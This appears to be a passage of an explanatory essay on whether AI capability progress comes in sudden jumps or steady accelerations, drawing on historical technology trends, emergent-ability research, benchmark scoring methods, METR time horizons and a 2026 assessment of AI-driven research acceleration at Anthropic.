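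Frequent records can keep a sharp acceleration from registering as a discontinuity. Jet-propelled cars raised the pace of land speed records from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, but the new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of the long-run average. When AI Impacts treated the data as several shorter trends, it found four jumps of 12 to 25 years. Telling a jump in AI from an acceleration therefore requires frequent measurements as well as a long record.

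### Which measures jump

AI Impacts also sorted its trends by what they measure. Some measure a feature, which is one desirable quality, such as the length of a ship. Others measure performance, which is closer to the technology's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. The table includes jumps that were not robust.

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of at least 10 years | With a jump of at least 100 years |
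|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

This is roughly what one would expect if competition smooths progress in the things people most want. But product features are also easy to measure, which may be partly why the group chose them and found jumps in them. At least half of the 73 jumps in product features came from two subjects, warships and tall structures. Only three trends measured value. None of them jumped, but Grace notes that they were especially hard to measure.

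Small changes to a measure can greatly change how far ahead of trend an advance appears. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of trend for the tallest structure ever built, because the pyramids had held or nearly held that record for so long. It was only 54 years ahead for the tallest structure standing at the time. In his study of trips around the world, Sempere found that the first circumnavigation by plane, in 1931, was 11 years ahead if each day saved counts equally, and about 40 years ahead if each halving of the time counts equally. For Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, the figures were one year and 27.5 years. The larger figures seem more sensible, because a trend in which each day counts equally would eventually have predicted negative travel times.

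Famous inventions did not reliably cause jumps. Penicillin produced no discontinuity of ten years in American syphilis cases or deaths, and the steepest fall in deaths began slightly before the drug was widely available. Doctors already had a drug nicknamed the "magic bullet". Penicillin does not seem to have been much more effective for patients who took it, but it was far less unpleasant, which made patients more likely to get treated. AI Impacts also looked for a jump in the total burden of treatment, but that was already falling fast, since not long before, doctors had been using mercury and deliberately infecting patients with malaria.

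The number of adjustable parameters in an AI model is a feature, like the length of a ship. A score on a realistic task is closer to performance, and the full cost of finished work is closer to value. The historical data weakly suggest that jumps are most likely in features, where they matter least.

### Chess and image recognition

Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used ratings from a Swedish association that plays programs against each other on standard hardware. The best rating rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, except for a four-year jump in 2008. Better software accounts for only part of that jump, because the association introduced faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program.

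Chess programs also improved smoothly as they overtook people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, but one match does not show which player is stronger overall. The best program's rating did not pass the best human's until 2006, by 2,902 to 2,851. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* estimates that computers took around 49 years to go from beginner level to that point. Programs have kept improving since. Chessdom, a chess news site, reported that the leading program, Stockfish, gained nearly 200 rating points in the four years after February 2021.

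AlexNet is the better test because it is the example people usually give of a jump in AI. This neural network entered the annual ImageNet contest for labelling pictures in 2012 and got 16.4% of the images wrong, while every other team that year and in the two years before got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of trend on the error rate, four years ahead on the logarithm of the error rate, and six years ahead on one divided by the error rate. AI Impacts prefers the last two measures because cutting errors from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%.

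The ImageNet contest was only two years old when AlexNet entered, so there was hardly a trend to depart from. AlexNet's gain equaled six years of progress at the earlier rate, three times as long as the contest had existed, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks. It is hard to think of a more important event in AI during that decade, yet AlexNet falls short of the ten-year threshold.

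The contest also shows how fast progress can be without a jump that AI Impacts would report. AlexNet was the first entrant to pass the group's benchmark for a human beginner. In 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, another system slightly exceeded the group's benchmark for a skilled person. AI thus crossed the human range in three years in image recognition, compared with nearly half a century in chess.

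### A survey that did not look for jumps

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, a sample he expected to be close to random. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

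Sempere based his judgements about discontinuities mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article, and recorded his reasons in *Added techprior database* (2020). He said he was unfamiliar with automation, and suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them. He justified a big jump in aviation by calling the Wright brothers more analytical and capable than anyone before them. This reasonably summarises their achievement, but does not measure how far ahead of trend it was.

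His criterion was also much looser than AI Impacts'. He guessed that a third of his 12 big jumps would turn out to be large and robust on closer study, which would leave four technologies out of 50, or 8%. He thought that AI Impacts' test of robustness excludes real jumps that have poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. AI Impacts had excluded that one because prices seem to have fallen about as sharply not long before, when paper replaced parchment.

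In the comments, a researcher from AI Impacts pointed out that the 32% applies only to candidates that had already passed two rounds of selection, so the two surveys measure different things. AI Impacts had studied eight of Sempere's technologies and found discontinuities in three, all large and robust, which suggested that Sempere's guess of one third might be too low. But a category like robotics contains many technologies, so it may have a jump somewhere even if jumps are very rare in each one. Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to settle the matter. He also found big jumps in the same share of broad and narrow categories, 24%.

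Another commenter thought the exercise was nearly useless, because with enough hindsight somebody can find a smooth graph behind any event, including the Industrial Revolution. They proposed asking whether an advance was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it. European ships may have improved steadily, but the change was abrupt for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that if people tend to explain jumps away, his 24% is a lower bound. That answers the objection about how jumps are counted, but not the question of who sees the trend, which matters when AI companies work in secret.

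The commenters also argued about GPT-3, which Sempere thought might have been a discontinuity for language models. One replied that OpenAI had only spent more to follow a known relationship between model size and prediction error. The commenter then imagined a secret American project that had spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Even spending ten thousand times as much would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in training computation, so AI Impacts would not have reported it.

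### How major technologies usually begin

Rick Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) draws four tentative generalisations from his years of work on the AI Impacts cases. One is that first versions are almost always bad. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first nonstop flight across it ended in a crash landing in Ireland. The first equipment for purifying penicillin could not produce enough to save the first patient. Inventors who want to show that something works at all usually give up other qualities to do so sooner.

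Progress tends to speed up after a new technology replaces an old one. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their speed across the Atlantic, and steamships doubled it again in about 50. The brightness of the most intense lights had been doubling about every ten years, but after the invention of the laser in 1960 it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. Computer hardware is an exception, because it improved at a steady rate through several changes in the underlying technology.

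Korzekwa also found that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before a famous one, often after a long period of stagnation. These earlier advances were often large enough to remove most of the jump he had expected to find. He acknowledges that this pattern may simply reflect the fact that nearly everything was speeding up between 1700 and 1950. Finally, experts tend to disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed, and some Manhattan Project scientists thought the first bomb would fail completely.

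Most of his cases began as candidates for a discontinuity, so they have the same bias as the main investigation. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong.

Nuclear weapons are Korzekwa's clearest exception to the rule that first versions of a technology are bad. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce material. Korzekwa thinks that without these constraints, its engineers would probably have first built a crude test device too large to use as a weapon. He infers that a multibillion-dollar government project could similarly produce a first AI system that is already dangerous.

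Large AI companies spend money on that scale and do some of their work in secret. But they can test an idea cheaply on a small model and earn money from imperfect versions, so they have much less reason to skip those versions. A single very expensive training run with an untested method would be closer to the exception. Byrnes's new algorithm fits neither pattern well, since it would be cheap to test but already strong by the time people noticed it.

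### Whether these technologies resemble AI

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) doubt that history can settle such questions. They argue that the leading disagreements about whether human-level AI would transform society are subjective, philosophical disagreements about technological change, past and future. They are partly right, since people who expect a jump tend to choose nuclear weapons as their precedent, and people who don't can choose chess. But the historical jumps had specific mechanisms, so researchers can check whether AI meets the conditions for each one instead of relying on a general resemblance.

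A range threshold requires an ability that improves unnoticed until some other quality is good enough. AI plausibly meets this condition in many jobs. A jump like that of the *Great Eastern* requires a measure that few people are competing to improve, but many people now compete to make AI more generally useful. A jump like that of nuclear weapons requires a far more powerful principle that nobody has yet used. Nobody can rule out such a principle, but the few historical examples do not make one likely for any given technology.

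The base rates also need converting, because they cover a jump at any point in a technology's history, while the dispute is about a jump near human level. Sempere estimates that an ordinary technology has a 10% chance of ever having a large, robust jump and, if it does, a 1% chance per year of having it. That gives about a 1% chance in any particular decade. For AI he raised the figures to 30% and 2%, mostly by intuition, which gives a 5% to 6% chance per decade.

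AI Impacts' figure of 14% fits the question better. It is roughly the chance that a trend passed any given level of progress during a large, robust jump, and human level is a level of progress rather than a date. The figure is still probably too high for an ordinary technology, because it comes from trends that people suspected of containing jumps.

All of these estimates concern jumps of a century or more, while the dispute over AI is about much smaller ones. Grace lists the distribution of smaller jumps as an open question.

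## How test scores can create or hide a jump

People usually use test scores to look for jumps in AI progress, but the same models can improve smoothly on one test and suddenly on another. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, when some noticed that language models seemed to gain certain abilities all at once as developers made them larger.

### Abilities that appeared abruptly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of the paper's examples, an arithmetic test that included adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several tenfold increases in training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same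 at 68 billion.

Such jumps can surprise even a model's developers. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on a test about the meanings of words in context. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's basic design was at fault. A Google model with much the same design and 540 billion parameters later passed the test.

These jumps appear as models get larger, not over time, and the sizes tested are often far apart. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The last model is 13 times as large as the one before it, so accuracy might have risen steadily at the untested sizes in between.

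### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had created most of these jumps. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all L digits are right. If mistakes are independent, then:

chance of a correct answer = p^L

When the answer is long, a smooth rise in p produces a sharp rise in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two kinds of arithmetic problem. When they scored the same answers by how many parts were wrong, the improvement was smooth. They also gave the models many more problems and found that the small models got some right, but so rarely that they had scored zero on a short test.

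BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, uses 39 main scoring methods, and two of them accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, so on a two-option question the score goes from zero to full marks when the correct option's probability rises from 49% to 51%.

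The effect is much larger on long tasks, like the 100-step projects discussed earlier. If accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, success on a 50-step task rises from about 0.5% (0.9^50) to about 60% (0.99^50). The table shows five imaginary models, released a year apart, each making half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

| Year | Steps right | Success on 50-step tasks | Task length with a 50% chance of success |
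|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 2 | 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 3 | 97.5% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 4 | 98.75% | 53% | 55 steps |
| 5 | 99.375% | 73% | 111 steps |

Accuracy per step seems to be levelling off, while the length of task the models can complete doubles every year. On a 500-step project, the first four models would each succeed less than 0.2% of the time and the fifth about 4% of the time, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

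The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

task length at 50% success = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task and that a single mistake ruins it. But in a test by Sinha and colleagues, accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models that had already made mistakes became more likely to make others. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models almost always got the first step right, yet even the best model was wrong more often than not within 15 turns.

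Reasoning models did not have this problem. GPT-5 could do more than 2,100 steps in one go, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could do 432. A test of single steps would have hidden most of the difference between these models, because nearly all would have scored close to 100%.

"Mirage" is therefore a misleading word for some of these jumps. A customer who needs all 50 steps to be right gets almost nothing from a model that is 90% accurate per step, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for that customer. But someone tracking accuracy per step could have predicted the jump.

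A smooth measure is not always enough to predict a jump in test scores. On six BIG-Bench tests, Wei and colleagues found that the models' prediction error was already falling at sizes where their scores were no better than chance. The falling error did not show at what size the scores would start to rise.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide steady gains, but they didn't think this fully explained the jumps. On a few tasks, including French-to-English translation, a jump remained even when they gave partial credit. Berti and colleagues add that partial credit can also mislead. For example, a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong, but it is off by 7,000. A score that gives credit for each correct digit may rise smoothly because it counts useless answers as partly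 right.

Several later experiments found sudden changes on continuous measures. In one that Berti and colleagues describe, Du and colleagues trained models of three sizes and measured the probability they gave to the right answers on two broad multiple-choice tests. Performance stayed near chance until the models' general prediction error fell below a certain level, then rose abruptly.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports on models trained on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. According to Berti and colleagues, a model memorised almost nothing from the biographies when their share was below a critical level, even if it saw each fact thousands of times. Prediction error also changed suddenly at that level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes sudden changes during training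 that appeared at the same time on several continuous measures, such as the length of the words a model produced.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that reconciles much of this evidence. They trained hundreds of small models of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random choices made in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. But someone who trained only one model of each size could see a leap if one model happened to fail and the next larger one succeeded.

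The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. They found a similar split after resetting the last part of a small language model 80 times and retraining it each time on data that included some multiple-choice questions. Some copies relearned how to answer in the required format, while others still scored near zero.

If frontier models behave in the same way, a company that can afford only one very large training run may see a real jump that nobody could have predicted with confidence, even though the odds of success had been improving steadily. Whether they do is still very uncertain, because nobody has trained a frontier model hundreds of times to find out. One change in the experiment was also abrupt across the whole group of models. No model below a certain size learned to add the longer numbers, but some models just above that size learned to do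 so very well.

Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Sun and Wang, who analysed two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. This is weak evidence against jumps within a single family of models, because if each family jumps at a different size, pooling thousands of models will produce a gradual curve.

Scoring explains many of the early jumps, but not all of them. The remaining jumps don't show that general ability increases suddenly as models grow. Most of them concern narrow skills or small models, and even the broad multiple-choice tests are weaker evidence than they look, since Zhao and colleagues attribute sudden gains on one of them to models learning the answer format.

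### How a capability index works

A test also stops being informative when the best models get nearly everything right. This is called saturation, and it often happens within months or a few years of a test's release. Progress then seems to stall, because scores cannot go above 100%.

A capability index gets around saturation by joining easy and hard tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

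score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. The slope sets how sharply scores rise when ability is near the test's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. With a slope of 1, raising ability from there one unit at a time takes the score to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Each unit is the same amount of progress on the index, but the first adds 23 percentage points to the score and the fourth adds only 3.

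Ability and difficulty can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from test scores. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests and used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit the scores best. Two models that never took the same test can still appear on one scale, as long as other models link their tests. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. On the original scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

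The index is least reliable for the most advanced models, where people most want to use it. Few models do well on the newest and hardest tests, so their difficulty is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated it. A single number also hides specialisation. Some Claude models did better on a coding test than the index predicted, and several did worse on a test that involved images. If test makers released many new coding tests, a model that is unusually good at coding might seem to jump in general ability.

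### How a time horizon works

METR's time horizon uses a similar curve but replaces the estimated difficulty of a task with the time a person needs for it. In Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, skilled people and AI agents attempted a set of 170 tasks, which took people between one second and 30 hours. For each AI, METR then fitted this formula:

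chance of success = σ(steepness × (log of time horizon − log of human time))

An AI has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes humans as long as its time horizon. Suppose an AI succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is one hour, and the curve implies that it succeeds at 20% of five-hour tasks. This shape is fairly typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They had too little data to measure horizons reliably at very high success rates, such as 95%.

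The length of a time horizon depends on whom METR times. On a few problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally maintained it. Using faster people would shorten every time horizon, but the growth rate would stay the same if they all shrank by the same factor. The choice of tasks has a similar effect, because a set that is easy for AI raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

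Saturation is a problem here too. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model often fails, and it has few of these for the best models. If a set has only ten tasks longer than 16 hours, two lucky successes could raise a model's success rate on them from 40% to 60% and move its horizon from below 16 hours to above it. This is why the error bars are widest for the newest models, where a jump would matter most.

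The tasks also have to be easy to grade, because a computer program scores every attempt. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks. Time horizons could therefore rise faster than ability at work that is harder to check. Kwa and colleagues found that AI was worse at messier tasks of the same length, but was improving on them at about the same rate.

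In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of AI answers to text-based tasks from across the American economy. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The success rate fell much more slowly with task length than on METR's tasks, dropping by only about 7 percentage points when a task was ten times as long.

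A curve this flat can turn a modest gain in success rate into an enormous gain in time horizon. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. On Mertens and colleagues' curve, that equals handling tasks more than 40 times as long at the same success rate. On the steeper curve of the 12-minute example, the same ten-point gain would equal handling tasks only about 1.7 times as long. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is improving gradually across a wide range of work, rather than suddenly mastering tasks of one length after another. This is plausible, but the workers estimated the task lengths themselves, and errors in their estimates would also flatten the curve.

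### Stretching the scale

The same progress can follow a straight line when plotted in index points and curve sharply upwards when plotted as time horizons in hours. Ho and colleagues found that a model's score on their index predicts the logarithm of its time horizon quite well. The frontier was gaining about 0.55 index points a year, which corresponds to time horizons growing more than sevenfold a year.

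Neither scale has a uniquely correct spacing. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that the size of a score gain means little unless the test has natural units. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. If a model's score suddenly rises by 20 percentage points, the model has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill that all 60 problems needed.

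Suppose four yearly models score 10, 20, 30 and 70 out of 100. By AI Impacts' formula, the last model is three years ahead of a linear trend. An analyst then finds that the 40 questions only the last model answered correctly all depend on one skill, and decides that together they should count for 10 points. The scores become 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the jump disappears. An analyst free to stretch or compress any part of the scale could turn any rising series into a straight line.

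The essay treats METR's time horizons as one of the more natural measures, because hours mean something outside the test. But each doubling of the time a task takes people need not make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and estimates the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI from the data instead of assuming it. It finds that tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI.

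An AI can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. A small improvement could carry a model across most of the flat stretch and look like a jump. Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted success on held-out tasks better than the standard method did, and it changed some models' horizons considerably. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why the relationship between time and difficulty should stay the same beyond 30 hours, so a future jump in measured horizons could come from another flat stretch.

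Stretching a test's scale cannot change the order of the models or when they appeared. If no other company matches a new model for two years, its lead is two years whatever the test's units. Sempere measured the *Great Eastern*'s lead this way. But nobody can know the length of a lead until rivals have caught up.

### How soon an acceleration would show

A lasting acceleration should eventually show up on a capability index even if single scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to find out how long this would take. They simulated models whose rate of improvement suddenly doubled and tests that became harder at a steady pace. They then fitted the index to the resulting scores and looked for a point where the index began to rise faster.

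With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected the doubling two to three months after it began. At a normal pace of 0.55 units a year, three months at double speed would put the frontier about 0.14 units ahead of trend, which is the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The amount of noise mattered much more than the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long. Detection also took longer if progress sped up for only a quarter of the models, as might happen if one company pulled ahead.

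The method gives many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. Suppose a real doubling occurs in a quarter of the periods checked, and the method never misses one. At the 38% rate, 100 periods would produce 25 correct alarms and about 28 false ones, so slightly more than half of the alarms would be false. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

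Detecting a real acceleration would probably take longer than it did in the simulation. Outsiders can only test models that companies have released, and new tests do not become harder at a perfectly steady pace. When Ho and colleagues applied the method to actual scores available in 2025, it placed a break in April 2024. The rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold.

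## Whether frontier capability has jumped or sped up

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports the same break in April 2024 that Ho and colleagues found, after which the best score on the ECI rose 90% faster. METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, so AI progress has accelerated at least once. It is harder to tell whether it accelerated again in 2026.

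The 2024 acceleration may also have covered fewer skills than these figures suggest. Epoch AI found no speed-up on an index built from WeirdML, a programming test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not trained models much for such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a speed-up. The measures that did show one mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can reward the right ones in training.

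### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, is the best candidate for a jump by a single model. METR put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, going from the bottom of the interval to the top, a rise of about 6.5 times, takes about ten months. METR's measurement is therefore too imprecise to show whether Mythos Preview was on trend or a few months ahead of it.

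The jump is easier to see on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, where the model came roughly four months ahead of the old trend. The title of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* implies a lead of more than six months. The post warns that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to the tests it uses itself, which would inflate AECI scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones. The writer Ramez Naam has also questioned the size of the jump, using evidence from real work.

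The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to time horizons themselves, because succeeding half the time is a low standard for saying that an AI can do a task. He is right that a stricter standard would give shorter horizons. If the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons held for Mythos Preview, its 80% horizon would be only about three or four hours. But a stricter standard lowers every model's horizon, and it would change the growth rate only if reliability were improving at a different pace from task length. METR has too little data on very high success rates to check this.

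Some evidence supports Todd's suggestion that an unusually large training run caused the jump. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus models that had been Anthropic's best. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* guesses that training took about 10^27 operations. That would be in line with the industry's long-run trend but perhaps well above Anthropic's own.

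A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that the next Opus model, Opus 4.7, stayed on the earlier straight line, as one would expect if Anthropic had simply added a larger model size. The commenter also suggests a less comfortable explanation, that Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 to imitate Mythos Preview and the Opus line would have fallen behind without that training.

The guess about computation now looks doubtful. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 releases with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates were typically too high. Mythos Preview could still be an exception, since Kaplan was describing only most of the models.

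### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR examined these questions much more closely between August 12 and October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. The evaluators did not try the unreleased models.

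METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The team was not unanimous on the estimate.

The main public evidence is AECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on tests in the past year as in the two years before it.

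The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. This is the problem of stretching the scale again, and it is worse here because Anthropic's best models already get nearly everything right on many of the tests.

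When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. One is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do, in which case its own series might be the better guide to how much has changed. The published evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

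METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, so something else must have caused the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and that AI help had led them to try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

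AI mostly assisted people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

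The case therefore relies heavily on METR's judgement. That judgement is more credible because METR's staff initially expected no substantial acceleration, according to the blogger Zvi, and because Anthropic had privately reached a similar figure. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two, but Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. Both estimates draw on the same company's data, so Anthropic's adds less support than an outside measurement would.

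### A step or a steeper line

Mythos Preview was a single step if the models that came after it stayed the same distance above the old trend line, and part of an acceleration if that distance kept growing.

By October 2026, Anthropic's public models were still consistent with a single jump in capability, but its unreleased models were evidence against one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. In its documentation for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated a higher figure because it included the newer, unreleased models.

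Mixing released and unreleased models could make progress seem to speed up when it hadn't. If an analyst dated old models by their public release and new ones by the end of training, the new ones would seem to arrive early. METR had a better date, the day most Anthropic employees could start using a model. That date puts released and unreleased models on one timeline.

Model 2 alone is weak evidence that progress has sped up. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts it only 1.5 AECI points above Claude Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. Anthropic said Model 2 was not a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Much of the case for a lasting acceleration therefore seems to depend on the two models after it. However, Model 2 did much better than Mythos Preview on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Zvi suspects Anthropic built it for internal work and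 did not bother with many of the general skills that AECI measures.

The estimate depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. If the company's normal rate was a quarter higher than METR measured, an acceleration of 1.9 times shrinks to about 1.5. METR might also have underestimated the change. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, and says that AECI has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

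An acceleration can also end after a year or two. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent growth to companies spending more on reinforcement learning. Companies can increase that spending very quickly while it is a small part of the total, but they can go from 1% of their training computation to 50% only once. The post therefore predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

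METR found no major limit on algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

On balance, the evidence suggests that progress at Anthropic really sped up during 2026, rather than jumping once. How much it sped up is much less certain, and a few models released over a few months cannot show how long the acceleration will last. The evidence is also weaker for the whole industry, because METR's estimate for all developers is lower and nobody has examined another company's unreleased models in the same way.

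### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks its main result is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by far more, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra starts from effective compute. Suppose it used to double ten times in some period, four times from more computation and six from better algorithms. Twice the progress would mean twenty doublings in the same period. If computation still supplies four, algorithms must supply sixteen, about 2.7 times as many as before. Cotra's range for this factor is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it comes from AI.

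Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computation for experiments)

If the computation for experiments stays on its old path, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

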